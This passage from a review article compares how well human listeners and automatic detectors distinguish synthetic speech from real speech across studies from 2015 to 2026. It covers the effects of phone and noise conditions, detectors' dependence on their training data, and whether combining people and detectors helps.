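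Listeners easily detected some of the attacks but could hardly tell one of them, A10, from real speech. A10 uses one neural network to turn text into a description of the sound and another to turn that description into a waveform. The difference between its scores and those of real speech was only just significant (p = 0.012), which means it was tiny, given the number of scores. The listeners' scores would put a random A10 clip and a random real clip in the right order at most about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A similar calculation gives about 89% for VC-C1, the attack that fooled listeners most in 2015.

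Some of that gap may come from the listeners. They used their own equipment, and they were instructed to ignore the content of the English, which suggests that many weren't native speakers. But the same listeners detected A11 much more easily, and A11 differs from A10 only in using an older method to produce the waveform. So inattention or poor English can't be the main reason they mistook A10 for real speech.

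In *Warning*, Mai and colleagues tested 529 people in English or Mandarin. About half judged single clips, correctly identifying 73% of the fakes and 68% of the real clips. Hearing five fakes beforehand raised confidence-weighted accuracy by less than four percentage points, so the example clips in the 2015 study may have helped only a little too. The other participants heard real and fake versions of the same sentence and picked out the fake 86% of the time, but someone answering a phone hears only one version.

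San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, used ElevenLabs, a commercial system, to clone Spanish and Japanese voices. They made at least three versions of each clip and kept the best. Their 54 listeners were native speakers of Spanish or Japanese, and half the clips were in the other language, which almost none of them spoke. They were right 59.11% of the time overall, about 65% in their own language and about 53% in the other.

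The table compares these results using d′ (sensitivity), again a rough calculation from pooled rates.

| Study | Fakes | Fakes recognised (%) | Real speech recognised (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wester and colleagues, wideband | 13 attacks from 2015 | 92 | 88 | 2.5 |
| *Warning*, single clips | One neural system, one speaker per language | 73 | 68 | 1.1 |
| San Segundo and colleagues, own language | ElevenLabs clones | 59 | 71 | 0.8 |
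| San Segundo and colleagues, other language | ElevenLabs clones | 45 | 61 | 0.1 |

Better listening conditions and more practice in 2015 probably explain part of the drop. But the drop is large, and the A10 result also suggests that synthetic speech became harder for people to detect.

San Segundo and colleagues found that familiarity with a celebrity's voice did not significantly help listeners detect artificial speech. A few listeners did use what they knew about the speaker, including one who noticed that an Andalusian celebrity was speaking with a Castilian accent and correctly called the clip artificial.

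*I Hear, Therefore I Trust* reports an even worse result, with 47 people doing worse than chance at detecting fully synthetic speech. This is partly because of the scoring. Participants marked the passages that sounded fake, and the researchers scored each fifth of a second, so anyone who marked only the most suspicious moment of a fake clip got most of that clip wrong. The same people rated real and synthetic voices differently, so they seem to have heard some difference without acting on it.

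Yamagishi co-wrote the 2016 proposal to combine people with detectors. In the 2025 study of Spanish and Japanese voices, he and his co-authors concluded that "human perception alone is no longer a reliable safeguard".

### Does the telephone still make it harder?

Terblanche and colleagues tested more realistic conditions than the 2015 telephone filter. They simulated a mobile call at the lowest data rate, ran speech through a Zoom call that was losing most of its incoming data, and mixed speech with noise from a crowded restaurant. They analysed the answers of 165 listeners, who each heard 32 clips, a mix of real speech and three attacks from the 2019 challenge, including A10.

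Listeners were right 56% of the time overall. That is lower than the 75% they would have scored by always answering "machine", since three-quarters of the clips were fake.

In clean audio, listeners took the two weaker attacks for human about 20% of the time. Restaurant noise raised this to about 45%, and the mobile line had a similar effect. Noise also made real speech more likely to pass as human, so it seems to have hidden flaws in general. The bad Zoom connection made everything sound more artificial, including real people. The telephone filter in the 2015 study had caused no shift in either direction.

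A poor line still makes weak fakes harder for listeners to detect. It made little difference for A10, because listeners already rated it about as human as real speech when the audio was clean. Terblanche and colleagues didn't test a detector, so their results can't show whether a poor line reduces accuracy more for people or for machines.

### Do machines still do better?

The specific failure of 2015 can be fixed. For the 2019 challenge, Wang and colleagues trained two simple detectors on several attacks, including a unit-selection system similar to SS-MARY. In the final test, the detector using the feature that Todisco and colleagues introduced in 2016 had an equal error rate of 0.00% on that system. The other detector, which had the same training but used different features, had a rate of 6.31%, so training examples alone weren't quite enough. On A10, an attack new to both detectors, the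 rates were 15.16% and 18.97%, respectively.

Müller, Pizzi and Williams (2021), in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes*, compared people and machines on the 2019 fakes using an online game in which 472 people competed against a detector. A simple detector scored 95%, compared with 80% for people, but it relied on the silence at the start and end of each clip, which in this database gives away whether the speech is real. When the researchers removed the silence and used a more advanced detector, people and the machine did about equally well. Both were right only 50% to 60% of the time on A10, and both caught more than 95% of the unit-selection fakes.

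Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated the game with 1,768 people and 138 synthesis and conversion systems. People were right 68.7% of the time and the detector 94.5%. People did worst on commercial systems, recognising 61.3% of their fakes. The detector did worst on systems that generate speech the way a language model generates text, where it was right 83.7% of the time, still more often than people (65.9%).

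This is the strongest recent evidence that machines are ahead, but it probably overstates their lead on unfamiliar fakes. The researchers built the detector themselves and trained it partly on internal data, and they don't report whether the training included speech from the systems in the test. If it did, many of the 138 systems were known attacks. Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices and is one of the commercial suppliers in the test. The paper describes the detector as stable since 2021 and gives its accuracy that year as 95.5%. That figure is close to the score of the detector that relied on silence, so it's a poor baseline.

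Other studies have found that detectors do much worse on unfamiliar speech. Mai and colleagues measured how often a detector rated a random fake clip as more likely to be fake than a random real one. Detectors trained on the same voices and synthesis system as the test clips did so 100% of the time. Detectors trained on other data did so only 25% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Individual listeners managed about 75%.

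*Deepfake-Eval-2024* tested open-source detectors on fakes that circulated in 2024, and the detectors scored 48% lower than on earlier benchmarks, on the same kind of measure. A drop that large would leave a nearly perfect detector little better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better but were still less accurate than forensic analysts. In *VoiceWukong*, the best of 12 detectors had an equal error rate of about 13.5%, and most were above 20%.

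So machines' advantage over people still depends heavily on their training data, much as it did in 2015. A good detector is far more accurate than a person on fakes like those it was trained on, but it may lose that advantage on new kinds. People are no longer a dependable backup, because the best recent synthetic voices fool them too.

### Have people become more suspicious?

Müller and Choong conclude that people detect fakes about as well as they did in 2021 but have come to distrust real speech. Between the two games, accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, while accuracy on real clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

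Players in 2026 were worse at separating real speech from fake, as well as slightly more inclined to answer "fake". The pooled d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.9. If players had only become readier to answer "fake", they would have rejected more real clips but also caught more fakes, about 80% of them. Instead, they caught slightly fewer than before.

This could be because the clips changed. The fake ones came from 138 systems instead of 13, many of them much newer. The real ones came from clean studio recordings in 2021 and from three other collections in 2026, one of them recordings of a single woman reading books aloud. Listeners can easily reject a real clip that sounds odd, whatever they think about deepfakes in general.

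The players also had less practice in 2026, averaging about 20 rounds each compared with about 32 in 2021. The minimum for inclusion was five rounds, down from ten. In both games, people improved over roughly the first 20 rounds.

The mix of real and fake clips may have mattered as well. Müller and Choong write that each clip had a 50% chance of being real. But people were right 64.1% of the time on real clips, 71.2% on fakes and 68.7% overall, which is only possible if about 65% of the judgements were of fakes. The paper's separate figures for newer and older systems imply nearly the same share. Players saw the correct answer after every round, so some may have learned that "fake" was the better guess.

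In other recent studies, listeners leaned the other way, towards believing what they heard. San Segundo and colleagues' listeners recognised about 66% of real clips and 52% of fakes. That study's instructions avoided the word "deepfake" because it might influence people, while Müller and Choong's game asked players to spot fakes. The task may therefore affect listeners' judgements more than any general loss of trust does. Still, players in 2026 called more than a third of real clips fake, which is a problem for anyone relying on listeners.

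### Do people and machines still make different mistakes?

In 2019, as in 2015, detectors missed some fakes that people caught. Listeners easily detected two attacks, A17 and A13, but Wang and colleagues' two detectors had equal error rates of 19.62% and 7.71% on A17, and 26.15% and 9.57% on A13.

The most detailed evidence comes from Warren, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Better Be Computer or I’m Dumb*. They played clips from three databases to 1,212 people in the United States, collected three answers to each clip and took the majority verdict. They also trained four detectors on each database and compared the detectors' average performance with the people's. On one database, people were right about 86% of the time and the detectors averaged 74%. On the other two, the detectors did slightly better.

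People missed more fakes than detectors did, and detectors rejected more real speech. This is almost the reverse of the 2015 result, when listeners rejected far more real speech than the detector did. How readily people or detectors label speech fake depends on the instructions, the training data and the threshold, so people aren't always the more suspicious of the two.

Participants' comments help explain their mistakes. Many believed that computers couldn't produce accents or breathing, and one participant accepted a fake because of an audible breath. The fakes that people caught and detectors missed were often ones that people described as robotic or poor in quality.

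Warren and colleagues also published how often people and machines were wrong about the same clip, which the 2015 study did not. Readers can use these figures to calculate how well combining the two would have worked on one of the databases, with 1,700 fake and 1,700 real clips.

| Who decides that a clip is fake | Fakes missed (%) | Real clips rejected (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | 32.5 | 14.6 | 1.5 |
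| Detectors (average of four) | 16.2 | 28.4 | 1.6 |
| Either people or detectors | 6.2 | 36.6 | 1.9 |
| Only both together | 42.5 | 6.4 | 1.7 |

Both ways of combining people's and detectors' judgments separate real from fake speech better than either group does alone, so their errors are different enough to be useful. But the gain is modest, and it took three listeners per clip. If a call centre had 10,000 callers, 100 of them fake, and flagged every call that either people or detectors classified as fake, it would catch about 94 fakes and wrongly flag about 3,600 real callers. Warren and colleagues judged both people and detectors too inaccurate at the time to form an effective system together.

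Another option is to pool more people's answers. In Mai and colleagues' study, averaging the answers of about 13 people per clip put real and fake clips in the right order about 95% of the time. That might suit a news organisation checking a recording, but a bank can't ask 13 people to listen to every call.

Müller and Choong suggest sending a clip to a person only when the detector's confidence is low. This would need far less human work, but they didn't test it. It would help only if people do better than the detector on those clips. On the language-model systems, where the detector did worst, people did even worse. The approach would also miss any fake that the detector classifies as human with high confidence, because no person would hear it. The data they released can't settle whether the approach would work, because they include the detector's classification of each clip but not its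 confidence.

Müller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with fake videos in which people who saw a detector's prediction became more accurate overall, but less accurate when the prediction was wrong. If call-centre staff behave the same way, a detector that misses a new kind of fake could also lead them to dismiss a correct suspicion.
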